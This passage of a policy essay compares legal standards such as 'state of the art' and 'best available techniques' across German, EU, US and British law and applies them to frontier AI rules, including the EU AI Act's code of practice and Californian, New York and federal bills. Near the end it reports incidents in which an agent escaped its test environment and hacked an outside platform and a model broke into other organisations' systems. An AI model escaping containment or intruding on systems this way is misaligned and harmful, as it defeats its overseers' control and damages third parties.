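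Builders finished the Kalkar reactor in the 1980s, but it never ran because the state government withheld the operating licence. Germany no longer licenses new nuclear power plants, so the test now matters only for changing or dismantling old ones.

### Europe's best available techniques

The EU's Industrial Emissions Directive requires large industrial plants to use the "best available techniques". The best techniques are those that most effectively protect the environment as a whole. They are available if the industry could use them under economically and technically viable conditions, even if nobody in the plant's country uses them yet. "Techniques" covers how a company designs, runs and closes a plant as well as the equipment it buys.

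An EU office in Seville coordinates the identification of the best available techniques. National governments, industry and environmental groups exchange data with the European Commission to produce a long reference document for each industry. The Commission then adopts the document's conclusions as a binding decision, including the emission levels that a plant using the best techniques should achieve. The EU aims to revise each document about every eight years, and local authorities have four years after new conclusions to update permits to match.

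A permit can limit what a plant emits but cannot require it to use a particular technique. An authority can set stricter limits than the conclusions require, but it can set weaker ones only where a plant's location or technical features would make the normal limits disproportionately expensive.

The rules make cost relevant at several points in this process, but it may matter less in practice. EU officials told Heselhaus that the Seville discussions are mostly technical and that participants usually treat a technique as available once somebody offers it for sale. German industry associations complain about this. A clause about economic viability therefore gives companies little protection if the people applying it are mainly engineers comparing performance.

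### American water and air law

The Clean Water Act of 1972 required American factories to limit their water pollution in two stages. By 1977 they had to meet limits based on the "best practicable control technology currently available", and later they had to meet stricter limits based on the "best available technology economically achievable". To set these limits, the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) studies each industry, chooses a technology and works out how much pollution a factory using it would discharge. That amount becomes a national limit, which a factory can meet in any way it likes.

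For best practicable technology, the EPA normally averages the performance of the best existing plants and compares the total cost with the benefit of cleaner water. For best available technology, it can use the single best plant as its model or borrow a method from another industry. It must still consider cost, but it mainly has to show that the industry as a whole can afford the technology, not that the benefits exceed the cost.

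The Act tells the EPA to review best-available limits at least every five years, but a review need not lead to a new limit. The agency set limits for steam power plants in 1982 and did not substantially update them until 2015. Even then, it kept settling ponds as the best available technology for some kinds of wastewater, although its own evidence showed that ponds removed dissolved metals poorly. A federal appeals court rejected that part of the rule in 2019.

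American air law avoids some of this delay by setting the benchmark afresh for each new plant. Where the air already meets national standards, a large new plant must use the "best available control technology". The permitting authority, usually a state agency, decides what that is case by case, considering energy use, environmental side effects and cost. Under the EPA's usual method, the applicant lists every available control, rules out any that would not work at its plant, and ranks the rest by effectiveness. It must then use the most effective one unless it can justify a weaker one.

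Regulators who reject the best control as too expensive need evidence that it is. When a zinc mine in Alaska wanted a new generator, state officials first identified a control that would cut its nitrogen oxide emissions by 90 percent, then accepted one that would cut them by 30 percent. They said the better control was too expensive, but the mine's owner had not given them the financial information to support that. In 2004 the Supreme Court held that the EPA could block construction.

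Where the air is already too dirty, a new plant must achieve the "lowest achievable emission rate", which is the stricter of two limits. The first is the strictest limit in any state's air-quality plan for that kind of plant, unless the owner shows that nobody can achieve it. The second is the strictest limit that such a plant has achieved in practice. The owner cannot object that the control is too expensive for its own plant. The EPA's guidance makes an exception only if the cost would prevent anyone from building such a plant.

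Under a rule like that, one rival's cyber range would set the standard for every frontier developer, whatever it cost. If the standard were instead based on the average of the best companies, as in the rule on best practicable technology, the fixed exercises might still be the benchmark.

A well-known weakness of the air rules is that an old plant can generally keep its old limit until its owner makes a major change. This matters a lot for a power station that runs for forty years. It would matter less for AI models, which developers replace often, if each major release counted as a new plant.

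### Britain's "reasonably practicable"

British safety law requires employers to protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable". The standard interpretation of that phrase comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), where a miner died when the side of an underground roadway collapsed. The board argued that shoring up every roadway would be too expensive. The Court of Appeal replied that not every roadway needed shoring up, and that the board had not shown that securing this one was impracticable.

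Lord Justice Asquith described the test as weighing the risk against the money, time and trouble of preventing it. The employer escapes liability only if it proves a "gross disproportion" between them, meaning that the risk is insignificant compared with the sacrifice. The employer should also make this comparison before the accident.

Hand's formula weighs the same factors, but it lets a company stop as soon as a precaution costs more than it saves. The British test requires some precautions that cost more than they save, though nobody has fixed how much more. At a public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station in the 1980s, Britain's safety regulator suggested that costs could reach about three times the benefits for risks to workers, and ten times for high risks to the public.

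In the four-level spending example, Hand's formula required the last step, costing $280 million, only if a disaster would cost at least $140 billion. A factor of three lowers that threshold to about $47 billion, and a factor of ten lowers it to $14 billion. For a $10 billion disaster, the developer could still refuse the step even with a factor of ten, because it costs 14 times what it saves.

The "reasonably practicable" standard therefore falls between reasonable care and a state-of-the-art duty with no exception for cost. It also does not rely on an official list of technologies, which could go out of date. Inspectors usually start from recognised good practice in the industry, but an employer with an unusual hazard has to work out for itself what more it could do.

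### Article 32 of the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, treats the state of the art as one factor rather than as the standard. Article 32 requires organisations to protect personal data with measures "appropriate to the risk". In choosing them, an organisation must take into account the state of the art, the cost of implementation, what it is doing with the data, and how likely and severe the harm to people could be.

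An organisation can therefore know about a better security method and decline to use it if the method is expensive and the data are not very sensitive. This standard is close to reasonable care, with added emphasis on keeping up with technology. That emphasis still has some practical effect, because an organisation that has never looked at newer methods cannot easily claim to have taken them into account.

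Enforcement has often concerned much more basic failures. In 2020 Britain's data-protection regulator fined British Airways £20 million after an attacker gained access to data on about 430,000 people. The regulator said the missing precautions would not have been very expensive or technically difficult, and that some came with the Microsoft operating system the airline already used. It therefore did not have to decide where the frontier of security research was.

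The EU's Court of Justice ruled on the burden of proof in 2023, after hackers stole millions of people's records from Bulgaria's tax agency. The court held that a successful attack does not by itself prove that the security was inadequate, but that in a claim for damages, the organisation must prove that its security was appropriate.

### What a drafter has to settle

A statute that uses the phrase "state of the art" without defining it leaves most of these choices open. The same choices arise under the EU code for AI models, and would arise under any American law that used the phrase.

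| Standard | Whose practice counts | Must it be proven in use? | Does cost count? | Who sets the benchmark, and when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German accepted rules | Most practitioners | Yes | Yes | Mostly private standards bodies, as they revise their rules |
| German state of the art | Leading practitioners | One success may be enough | Yes, but often secondary | Public committees and agencies, as technology advances |
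| German state of science and technology | Researchers | No | Not against a clear danger | The licensing authority, for each licence |
| EU best available techniques | The best plants anywhere | Tested, but not necessarily widespread | Yes | The Seville process, about every eight years |
| US best practicable technology (water) | The average of the best plants | Normally | Yes, against the benefits | The EPA, with periodic reviews |
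| US best available technology (water) | The best plant, or another industry | Shown to work somewhere | The industry must be able to afford it | The EPA, with a review at least every five years |
| US best available control technology (air) | The most effective control that suits the plant | Must be achievable | Yes | The permitting authority, for each new plant |
| US lowest achievable emission rate (air) | The strictest plant or state plan | Usually | Almost never | The permitting authority, for each new plant |
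| British "reasonably practicable" | Good practice, as a starting point | No | Only if grossly disproportionate | The employer, continuously |
| GDPR Article 32 | Not defined | Not defined | Yes | The organisation, continuously |

Using the best company's practice as the benchmark works only if the regulator can learn what that company does. Officials can measure a chimney's emissions, and the EPA keeps a public database of the controls that earlier permits required, but a frontier developer may keep its best test secret. A strict AI rule would therefore need a duty to disclose safety methods, at least to the regulator. Even then, a company might hesitate to invent a method that would raise its own costs.

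A law can treat proof differently for different tasks. Heselhaus points out that the EU's regulation on medical devices uses different formulas for different provisions. A plan for testing a device on patients must reflect the state of science and technology, while software development only has to follow the state of the art. An AI law could similarly require developers to use the latest research to decide which dangers to look for, but let them rely on safeguards already shown to work.

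The burden of proof may matter more than the formula for weighing cost. In an American negligence case, the hospital has to show that the range was worth its price. Under the British test, the employer has to show that a precaution was not worth taking. The Alaskan mine could not use a cheaper control because the financial evidence for it was lacking. Nobody can measure the chance of an AI disaster precisely, so whoever has the burden of proof will often lose.

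A published benchmark gives companies certainty about what to do, but it can become outdated. The power-plant limits stayed in place for 33 years, while a cyber range may be too easy within a year or two. If each company must identify the state of the art for itself, the standard stays current, but the company judges its own compliance. German courts offer a sensible compromise by treating the government's technical instructions as binding only until advances in science and technology make them outdated. An AI regulator could likewise publish minimum tests that stop being binding once better ones appear.

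The drafter must also decide whether using the best technology is enough for a company to go ahead. Under American pollution law, it often isn't. If a river would still be too dirty, the factory's permit must set a stricter limit. A new plant in a polluted area must also secure emission cuts elsewhere to offset its own. The Supreme Court held in 1987 that neighbours may sue a factory even if it obeys its water permit, under the law of the state where the pollution starts.

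A duty to run the best available test has the same gap. If the test shows that the model can black out a city, the developer has still complied by running it. Unless the law also sets a limit on acceptable risk, the developer can release the model anyway.

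## The EU rules for the most capable AI models

The AI Act, the EU's main AI law, requires developers of the most capable models to look for severe risks and reduce them. A voluntary code that accompanies the Act adds that a company should release a model only if the remaining risk is acceptable, but the company decides what level of risk is acceptable.

### What Article 55 requires

Article 55 of the Act applies to "providers", the companies that put AI models on the EU market, if their models pose systemic risk. A risk is systemic if it comes specifically from the most advanced capabilities, would significantly affect the EU market, and could spread through the many products built on a model. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

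CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, summarises the article as four duties (CSET, 2025). A provider must evaluate its models to identify systemic risks, assess and mitigate those risks, track and report serious incidents, and protect its models against digital and physical attack.

These duties are too broad to determine whether the developer in the grid case has to use the cyber range. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the code that covers systemic risk, is much more specific. Independent experts drafted it over nine months, and the Commission published it in July 2025.

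A company that signs the code can show that it complies with the Act by following it. CSET calls this a "presumption of conformity". The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the code more modestly, as an adequate tool for demonstrating compliance. Companies that don't sign must still obey Article 55 but can choose other ways to do so. The code also informs the Commission's assessment of those other ways, according to GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, so its definitions matter even to companies that don't sign.

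### Best practice, state of the art and "appropriate"

The chapter's glossary defines best practice as the methods that providers of these models accept as the best for assessing and reducing systemic risk at a given time. Common use is not enough, so if the developers who rely on the fixed exercises privately think the range is better, the exercises are customary but not best practice.

The state of the art is "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". A single company or university laboratory can advance it, whether or not providers have accepted the advance. Because the definition includes governance, a company could also fall behind by having a weak procedure for approving releases.

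Read literally, the definition makes the range best practice once every provider accepts it as the best test. Oddly, the state of the art must then be something better, even if nobody has built it. A sensible regulator would treat the range as both best practice and the state of the art until a better test appears.

A measure is "appropriate" if it is suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk. It can be best practice, the state of the art, or something newer than either. The word appears throughout the chapter, and by itself it would let a company argue for the least demanding of the three.

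Recital (a), one of the introductory statements that guide how the chapter is read, makes that argument harder to defend. In it, signatories recognise that appropriate measures will often require at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can "conclusively" rule out the risk.

If a model fails even the easy hacking exercises, the developer may be able to rule out an attack on the grid without using the range, after checking that the model didn't fail deliberately or because of a poor test set-up. But if the model does well, the exercises don't rule out an attack, and the developer needs the range or something at least as good.

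Neither the definitions nor the recital mentions cost. In the earlier spending example, a developer that spent $120 million still faced a 0.8 percent chance of disaster, so the risk had not been conclusively ruled out. The recital therefore points towards spending $400 million even if the disaster would cost only $10 billion, in which case reasonable care would let the developer stop at $120 million. The word "often" leaves some room to argue otherwise.

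### From the framework to the release decision

The chapter sets different standards for different parts of a developer's safety work.

| Task | Standard in the chapter | In the grid case |
|---|---|---|
| Writing and updating the safety framework | At least the state of the art | A plan for models that can attack infrastructure |
| Testing the model | At least the state of the art | The range, or an equally good test |
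| Working out how harm could happen and how likely it is | At least the state of the art | Tracing an attack from first access to blackout |
| Checking whether safeguards work | At least the state of the art | Trying to trick the model into helping an attacker |
| Choosing safeguards | Appropriate, and robust against attack | Refusals, monitoring or access for vetted customers only |
| Protecting the model from theft | Appropriate, with a list of specific measures | Encryption and limits on staff access |
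| Monitoring after release | Appropriate | Looking for signs of real attacks |

The chapter is strictest about finding and measuring danger, and gives companies more freedom in choosing safeguards. This division seems sensible because new tests can reveal dangers that older ones miss, while a new safeguard may not work. Recital (a) still affects the choice of safeguards, because it explains what "appropriate" will often mean.

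The developer starts with its safety framework, the written plan for assessing and reducing risk. It must give the framework final approval at least two weeks before putting the model on the market. It must then give an unredacted copy, within five business days of approval, to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules.

The developer must then consider four risks, whatever the model is like: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; loss of human control over the model; large cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The cyberattack category includes attacks on critical infrastructure, so the developer must consider attacks on the power grid.

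In its tests, the developer must draw out the model's abilities at least as skilfully as the criminals it is worried about would. The results must also be a fair guide to how the model behaves outside the test, which is hard to show with fixed exercises alone. The chapter gives 20 business days as a suitable minimum for most evaluations, so a developer would struggle to argue that four weeks on the range was an unreasonable delay. The developer must normally bring in independent evaluators too, unless a proper search finds nobody qualified.

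The developer then decides whether the risk is acceptable. It defines measurable levels of danger, based mainly on what a model can do, and includes at least one level that its model has not reached. One level might be completing an industrial attack on the range without human help. The developer must also explain why staying within its criteria keeps the risk acceptable, and add a safety margin in case the tests missed something or the safeguards fail. If the risk is unacceptable, the developer must withhold, restrict or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards, and assess it again.

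This partly fills the gap left by a duty only to run the best test, because a developer that finds it can't control a danger is not supposed to go ahead. This resembles the German rule for nuclear plants, except that a German authority decided whether a plant was safe enough, while the AI developer applies its own criteria. CSET answers that a company must set those criteria in advance, so it can't quietly relax them when a release is due. The company can still relax them by updating its framework and explaining the change to the AI Office.

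Measure 1.3 also requires the developer to keep its framework at least state-of-the-art and to review it every 12 months after release, or earlier if the developer has reason to think it is no longer adequate. The review covers whether the framework suits the models expected over the next year and whether the developer has followed it.

A company must also send the AI Office a separate report on each model. For its most capable models, it must normally update this report at least every six months. A material improvement in testing methods may also require an update. If a rival published a much better range in March, a developer that released its model in January might have to reconsider its assessment. This pace is far quicker than the eight-year cycle for European pollution standards.

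### The record of each choice

Measure 10.1 requires a signatory to keep track of why it chose each method it relies on to comply, whether that method is best practice, state of the art or something newer. The signatory need not store these reasons in one place, but it must be able to compile them if the AI Office asks.

A developer that used only the exercises would therefore have to justify that choice in the record. Pointing out that competitors use them too would support a claim about custom, which the chapter does not mention as a standard. The range's $5 million cost would not explain how the exercises had ruled out the danger.

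Signatories recognise in recital (f) that a provider may depart from the leading method if it shows equal or superior safety by more efficient means. The code treats such a method as an advance in the state of the art that deserves consideration for wider use. Suppose the developer builds a $500,000 simulation and shows that it finds everything the $5 million range finds. The developer can then use the simulation, and its rivals have a cheaper way to comply. Cost can therefore affect the choice of method, but only if the developer first proves that it is not giving up any safety.

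This is a good incentive to invent cheaper tests, though not better ones that cost more.

Recital (c) adds that risk assessment and mitigation, particularly the amount of detail in documents and reports, should be proportionate to the systemic risk. A company also need not repeat an assessment that is still suitable. A new model does not need new independent evaluations if it is no more capable or dangerous than one that has already passed a full assessment. Small companies can use simpler procedures. But proportionality here depends on the danger, not on the company's budget, so it would help the developer only if its model had weak hacking abilities.

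### Whether companies can set their own standard

The definition of best practice looks circular, because the providers that have to follow the chapter are also the companies whose opinion determines best practice. The experts who chaired the drafting assumed that there would be only about 5 to 15 such providers. If these providers all came to regard a cheap test as the best one, it would become best practice, whatever outsiders thought. The chairs also warned that the computing threshold could soon cover hundreds of models, in which case many companies well behind the frontier would help decide what best practice is.

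The other definitions address this circularity. Providers cannot lower the state of the art by agreeing among themselves, and recital (a) often requires at least that level. The circularity therefore weakens the minimum more than it weakens the usual requirement.

A harder problem is that each provider also argues that its own method is state-of-the-art. GovAI finds that the rules give providers considerable discretion over how they evaluate and report biological risks. Providers use different methods, baselines and reporting formats, so their results are hard to compare. If the AI Office cannot compare two tests, it cannot easily tell which one is at the forefront.

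The public can do even less because, as CSET points out, signatories have to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. In an open letter to EU leaders in November 2026, the AI researcher Stuart Russell and other signatories complained that the most demanding duties rest on the companies' own declarations. They wanted the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results itself (summarised in Uuk (2026), *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

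Another objection is that the glossary is vague. It does not specify how much evidence a method needs before it belongs to the forefront, or whether a company can fall short of a standard that a rival has kept secret. German law does require one successful use before a method counts as the state of the art.

The chapter is more precise than its glossary. Tests must be reproducible, for example through peer review or repetition by outsiders, which should exclude a method that exists only in one speculative paper. The security rules include a detailed list of measures, and a company may replace any of them with an alternative that achieves the same purpose. Companies must also plan for outside attackers at least as capable as about ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on an attack.

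Secret methods are a harder problem. Recital (e) encourages companies to share evaluation methods and infrastructure but does not require them to. The AI Office will see every signatory's reports, so it might learn about a private range unknown to other developers, but confidentiality rules limit what it can pass on. It might only be able to publish general guidance on what a good test should include, without revealing how the range's owner built its test.

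### Whether the AI Office can judge the forefront

All of this depends on officials who understand the technology. The chairs wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people and the whole team implementing the Act to 200. They also wanted a group of experts solely to follow developments at the frontier, because existing staff were always working to urgent deadlines.

The safety unit is still much smaller than that. The evaluation unit had 36 people when the enforcement powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). A New York Times investigation, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), put the AI safety unit at about 40 in September. Axel Voss, a conservative member of the European Parliament, complained that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like.

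The AI Office does have outside help. In June 2026 the Commission appointed a scientific panel of independent experts, who can alert it to systemic risks. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser on testing and opened a channel for whistleblowers. The record under Measure 10.1 also saves the office some work. Forty people could not design the best test for every danger, but they could ask a company why it rejected a better-known test and have the panel examine the answer.

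That might be enough to catch a developer that is clearly behind. It is less likely to settle a dispute over two advanced tests when the company knows far more about its model than the officials do.

### Keeping the code current

When the Commission published the code, the chairs asked it to commit to regular reviews, for example every two years, with emergency updates only in very rare cases. Between reviews, the AI Office would issue guidance on new developments. A predictable schedule would help companies plan, and a review every two years would be less work than the original drafting.

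The Commission's page on the code still gives July 2025 as its publication date and mentions no revision. The lack of revision matters less than it would for a fixed list of tests, because a state-of-the-art duty becomes stricter as the state of the art advances. But some details can become outdated. Attackers with AI agents might do much more with €1 million than they could in 2025, and the duty to plan for them would still be based on the old figure unless the company also took newer threats into account.

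The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report from October, interprets Commitment 8, which covers who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. Measure 8.1 divides this responsibility into four jobs: overseeing how the company handles risk, managing the risk itself, supporting and monitoring that work, and giving assurance that it is adequate. The report analyses the wording and purpose of the rules, compares them with best practices in other safety-critical industries, and offers priorities and a checklist.

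One way to satisfy Measure 8.1 is to have an executive, such as a chief risk officer, monitor risk, provided that person does not also run research or product development. Someone responsible for both monitoring risk and meeting a launch date would have a reason to resist a four-week delay.

Comparison with other industries also partly avoids the circularity of relying on what AI companies accept. Where AI companies have little experience of managing disasters, officials can look at what older industries have learned. This works better for lines of responsibility than for tests of hacking ability, which have no close equivalent in those industries.

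### Signatures and enforcement in late 2026

The Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, and it is not on the list.

Article 55 has applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate models and order a company to change its practices. It can also fine a company up to 3 percent of its global turnover or €15 million, and refusing a request for information is itself an offence (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). In extreme cases, the Commission can restrict or recall a model. A Commission spokesman publicly mentioned that power in September when a journalist asked about recent incidents involving OpenAI's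 agents (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. It asked some of the most advanced developers how they protect their models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

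The AI Office sent further requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents that summer. An OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model had broken into the systems of three other organisations. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), the developers had volunteered some documents, but the AI Office considered these insufficient.

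The scientific panel contributed questions. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* says officials asked the companies about every case in which a model had broken out of containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessment and security. By early December 2026, the enforcement steps the Commission had made public were requests for information, not fines or recalls. The November open letter urged it to use its stronger powers as well.

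These cases may not settle what counts as the state of the art, because the Act might not have applied to the companies at the time. The Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and lawyers quoted in the press argue that this exemption covers the incidents. Their argument is weaker if a company was already selling the model involved, and Stan describes one of the two OpenAI models as the company's flagship.

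The code goes further than the exemption suggests. Signatories promise to manage systemic risk throughout a model's life, including during development, and to use isolated computing environments to reduce the risk that a model escapes. But the code is voluntary, and the Commission's fines are for breaking the Act. If the lawyers are right, the developer in the grid case could let a new model escape from a badly built range before release without breaking Article 55, even though it would break its promises under the code.

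## American frontier AI laws and bills

In 2024 California nearly made reasonable care a statutory duty for frontier developers. The three states that have since passed frontier AI laws set weaker requirements. Developers must publish a safety framework but can largely decide what goes in it. Members of Congress proposed several stricter rules in 2026, and the newest was still an outline in late November.

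### SB 1047 and "reasonable assurance"

State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It required developers to write a "safety and security protocol", the bill's term for a safety framework, to prevent catastrophes such as mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. Much of the debate over the bill was about how good the protocol had to be and when the state could punish a developer for a bad one.

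The July 2024 version of SB 1047 required enough testing to give "reasonable assurance" that a model would not cause a catastrophe. Amendments in August changed this to "reasonable care" throughout. Writing for one of the bill's sponsors in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Calvin explains that the standard changed because models can behave in unexpected ways, nobody can foresee every harm, and reasonable care is already the most common standard in tort law. The amended bill also listed factors for judging a developer's care, including the quality of its protocol and how well it had investigated the risks.

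Reasonable assurance requires a developer to justify its confidence in the model, while reasonable care requires it to justify its own conduct. In the earlier spending example, a developer that spent $400 million, the state-of-the-art level, still faced a 0.6 percent chance of disaster. Probably no one would call this reasonable assurance if the disaster could kill thousands of people. If it isn't reasonable assurance, the developer can't lawfully release the model however much it spends, and must wait for better methods, as under Germany's formula for nuclear plants. Under reasonable care, the developer could release the model after spending $120 million if the disaster would cost $10 billion, or $400 million if it would cost $200 billion.

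The amended bill still prohibited releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of catastrophe. But a developer could at least argue that a small remaining risk was reasonable, given the model's benefits and the cost of further precautions.

Frontier developers already owed reasonable care under tort law, so the August wording added little to the standard. The bill's main additions were the published protocol, outside audits, enforcement by the state's attorney general, and clearer liability for misuse by other people. The amendments still followed ordinary tort law on misuse, making a developer liable only if its model had caused or "materially enabled" the harm. If the grid attacker could have carried out the attack just as easily without the model, the developer would not be liable.

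### Anthropic's case against enforcement before harm

Anthropic (2024) told the California Assembly in July that it would support the bill only if legislators amended it. Its main objection was that the state could seek large penalties when no harm had occurred. Anthropic thought such penalties might suit a mature industry, but said best practice in AI safety was still a subject of original research. It said its own safety framework, the industry's first, was less than a year old. Although senior staff had spent months drafting the framework, the first product launch under it exposed many ambiguities. Anthropic argued that officials who had never built a frontier model could easily require the wrong precautions and lock the whole industry into them.

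Anthropic proposed that each company publish a protocol and that the state not dictate its contents. Before any harm, officials could act only if a company failed to publish or follow its protocol, made false statements about it, or created an imminent risk of catastrophe. After a catastrophe, the quality of the protocol would help determine whether the company had taken reasonable care. If the protocol fell short of best practice in a way that contributed to the catastrophe, the company would share liability, even if the catastrophe was an attack by a criminal.

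This would have given companies room to experiment and a reason to do so carefully. But if best practice is too unsettled for a regulator to enforce, a jury will also struggle to identify it. The jury's one advantage is that it knows how the disaster happened, but it gets involved only afterward, when the damages may be far more than the company can pay.

The August amendments gave Anthropic about half of what it wanted. They limited financial penalties to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. They also dropped a planned agency, the Frontier Model Division, and gave its main tasks to an existing one. The attorney general could still ask a court to order compliance before any harm occurred.

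In a letter to Governor Gavin Newsom that month, Anthropic (2024) judged that the bill's benefits now probably outweighed its drawbacks, though it wasn't certain. One of its remaining concerns was the audits. Auditors would have had to check compliance with the whole bill, including its language on reasonable care, under binding rules that a state agency would write, so they would have had to judge a developer's care before anything had gone wrong.

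The same letter suggested that detailed rules might make sense in as little as two to three years, once best practices were better established. The two-year mark passed in August 2026 with some of the necessary methods still missing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law, objects that the blueprint's severe-risk evaluations and third-party audits depend on methods that do not yet exist.

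### The other critics and the veto

Many of SB 1047's other critics cared less about the standard than about who would have to meet it. Developers of open models, which anyone can download and modify, feared that the bill would make them responsible for other people's changes. The August amendments partly addressed this concern by exempting anyone who spent less than $10 million on computing to adapt an existing model. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules published by the Washington think tank CSIS, says that one of the bill's most controversial provisions was a "kill switch", a requirement that developers be able to shut a model down completely. None of the newer state bills that CSIS examined in California, New York, Illinois and Michigan includes one.

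Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025), published by the industry association CCIA, attributes the veto to the bill's breadth and its failure to focus properly on risk. In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, although smaller specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it did not account for whether a system was used in a high-risk setting.

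Those objections concern the bill's scope, and they would apply equally to a bill that required developers of the same models to meet the state of the art, or only to publish a plan. The veto is therefore poor evidence that reasonable care is unworkable as a statutory standard for preventing AI catastrophes. None of the three states that have since passed frontier AI laws has tried that standard.

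### What California, New York and Illinois enacted

Newsom also commissioned an expert report, which in June 2025 recommended more transparency and the use of outside evaluators. He signed Wiener's second bill, SB 53, that September. Winshell (2025) reports in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that the bill lost safety and liability provisions after lobbying by the technology industry.

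New York's RAISE Act changed in a similar way. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of models that posed certain risks (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December after negotiating amendments that dropped the ban. According to Carnegie Endowment (2026), the amended act "harmonizes directly" with SB 53. Illinois followed with SB 315 in 2026.

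| Provision | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | Required | Required | Required |
| Risk assessment and mitigation | Required | Required | Required |
| Outside evaluation or audit | Developer must disclose whether it used one | Developer must disclose whether it used one | Required |
| Incident reports to the state | Required, with deadlines that depend on severity | Required within 72 hours | Required |
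| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
| Kill switch | No | No | No |

None of these laws sets a level of safety that a model must reach. SB 53 requires a large developer to describe in its framework how it takes account of recognised standards and best practices, but not to adopt any particular one. The developer must then comply with that framework, so it decides how demanding its duty is.

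In the grid case, a developer whose framework promises a cyber range test breaks the law if it skips the test, while a rival whose framework promises only the fixed exercises complies by running them. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise both to promise as little as possible. Anthropic similarly warned in its August 2024 letter that, with transparency alone, companies could "declare very weak safety and security practices" and face only public disapproval.

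An outside audit solves only part of this problem. An auditor can catch a company that violates its own framework, but if the law requires the auditor only to check the company's conduct against that framework, a company that follows a weak framework will pass.

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) considers mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) defends California's SB 53 as a way to gather evidence, since legislating too early may entrench rules that don't work, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious risks. SB 53 lets companies design their own precautions and gives officials information to check the companies' claims. Ziosi sees the law as a first step and argues that California should later strengthen its system for evaluating models.

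The laws may also make negligence suits easier to win. In *The T.J. Hooper*, the cargo owners could show that one towing line already supplied radios. A hospital suing over the blackout would need similar evidence that other developers use cyber ranges, which they normally keep private. If one developer's published framework describes its range, the hospital's lawyers can cite it. They can also cite the defendant's own framework if it promised a test that nobody ran. These laws do not themselves require reasonable care, but they could raise what a jury expects of a reasonable company.

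### The Senate's "duty of care"

Federal interest grew after Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model in April 2026. The model could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. According to CSIS, the White House briefly considered requiring a government review before release, but its June executive order created only a voluntary one.

By September, Senate negotiators John Thune, the Republican majority leader, Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, were discussing a mandatory duty of care. *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Rozen, 2026), a Reuters article, reported that the proposal would have let the commerce secretary demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and send government auditors to test its products. Reuters could not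 establish what would count as "reasonable".

Despite its familiar wording, this proposal would have reversed the burden of proof in a negligence case. The developer would have had to prove to a politician, before any injury occurred, that it had been careful.

Without a definition, the secretary could also choose among very different standards. One secretary might accept whatever most of the industry does. Another might weigh each precaution's burden against the harm it prevents, as Judge Hand did, and a third might insist on the most advanced test available. A statute could limit this discretion by listing factors, as the amended SB 1047 did, and by specifying whether following industry custom is enough.

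The negotiators were also considering giving federal courts a role when the government wanted to block a release, and barring states from enforcing their own laws on some AI risks. President Trump said existing powers were adequate, which suggested he would not sign a bill with new rules. By the end of September the talks had stalled. Cruz said there was no bipartisan agreement on the bill and that any committee vote would have to wait until after the November election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

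### The FRONTIER Act's test of benefits against risks

The House has a much more detailed bill. In June 2026, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would have blocked state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Obernolte then turned part of that draft into a separate bill (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). That bill is H.R. 9925, and Trahan is one of its five original cosponsors (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Trahan proposed revisions in November, so the July text described here may not be final.

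The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) divides developers into tiers. A developer is large if it has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. Large developers must publish a safety framework, comply with it, and hire an outside auditor every year to check that they do. These requirements resemble those in the state laws.

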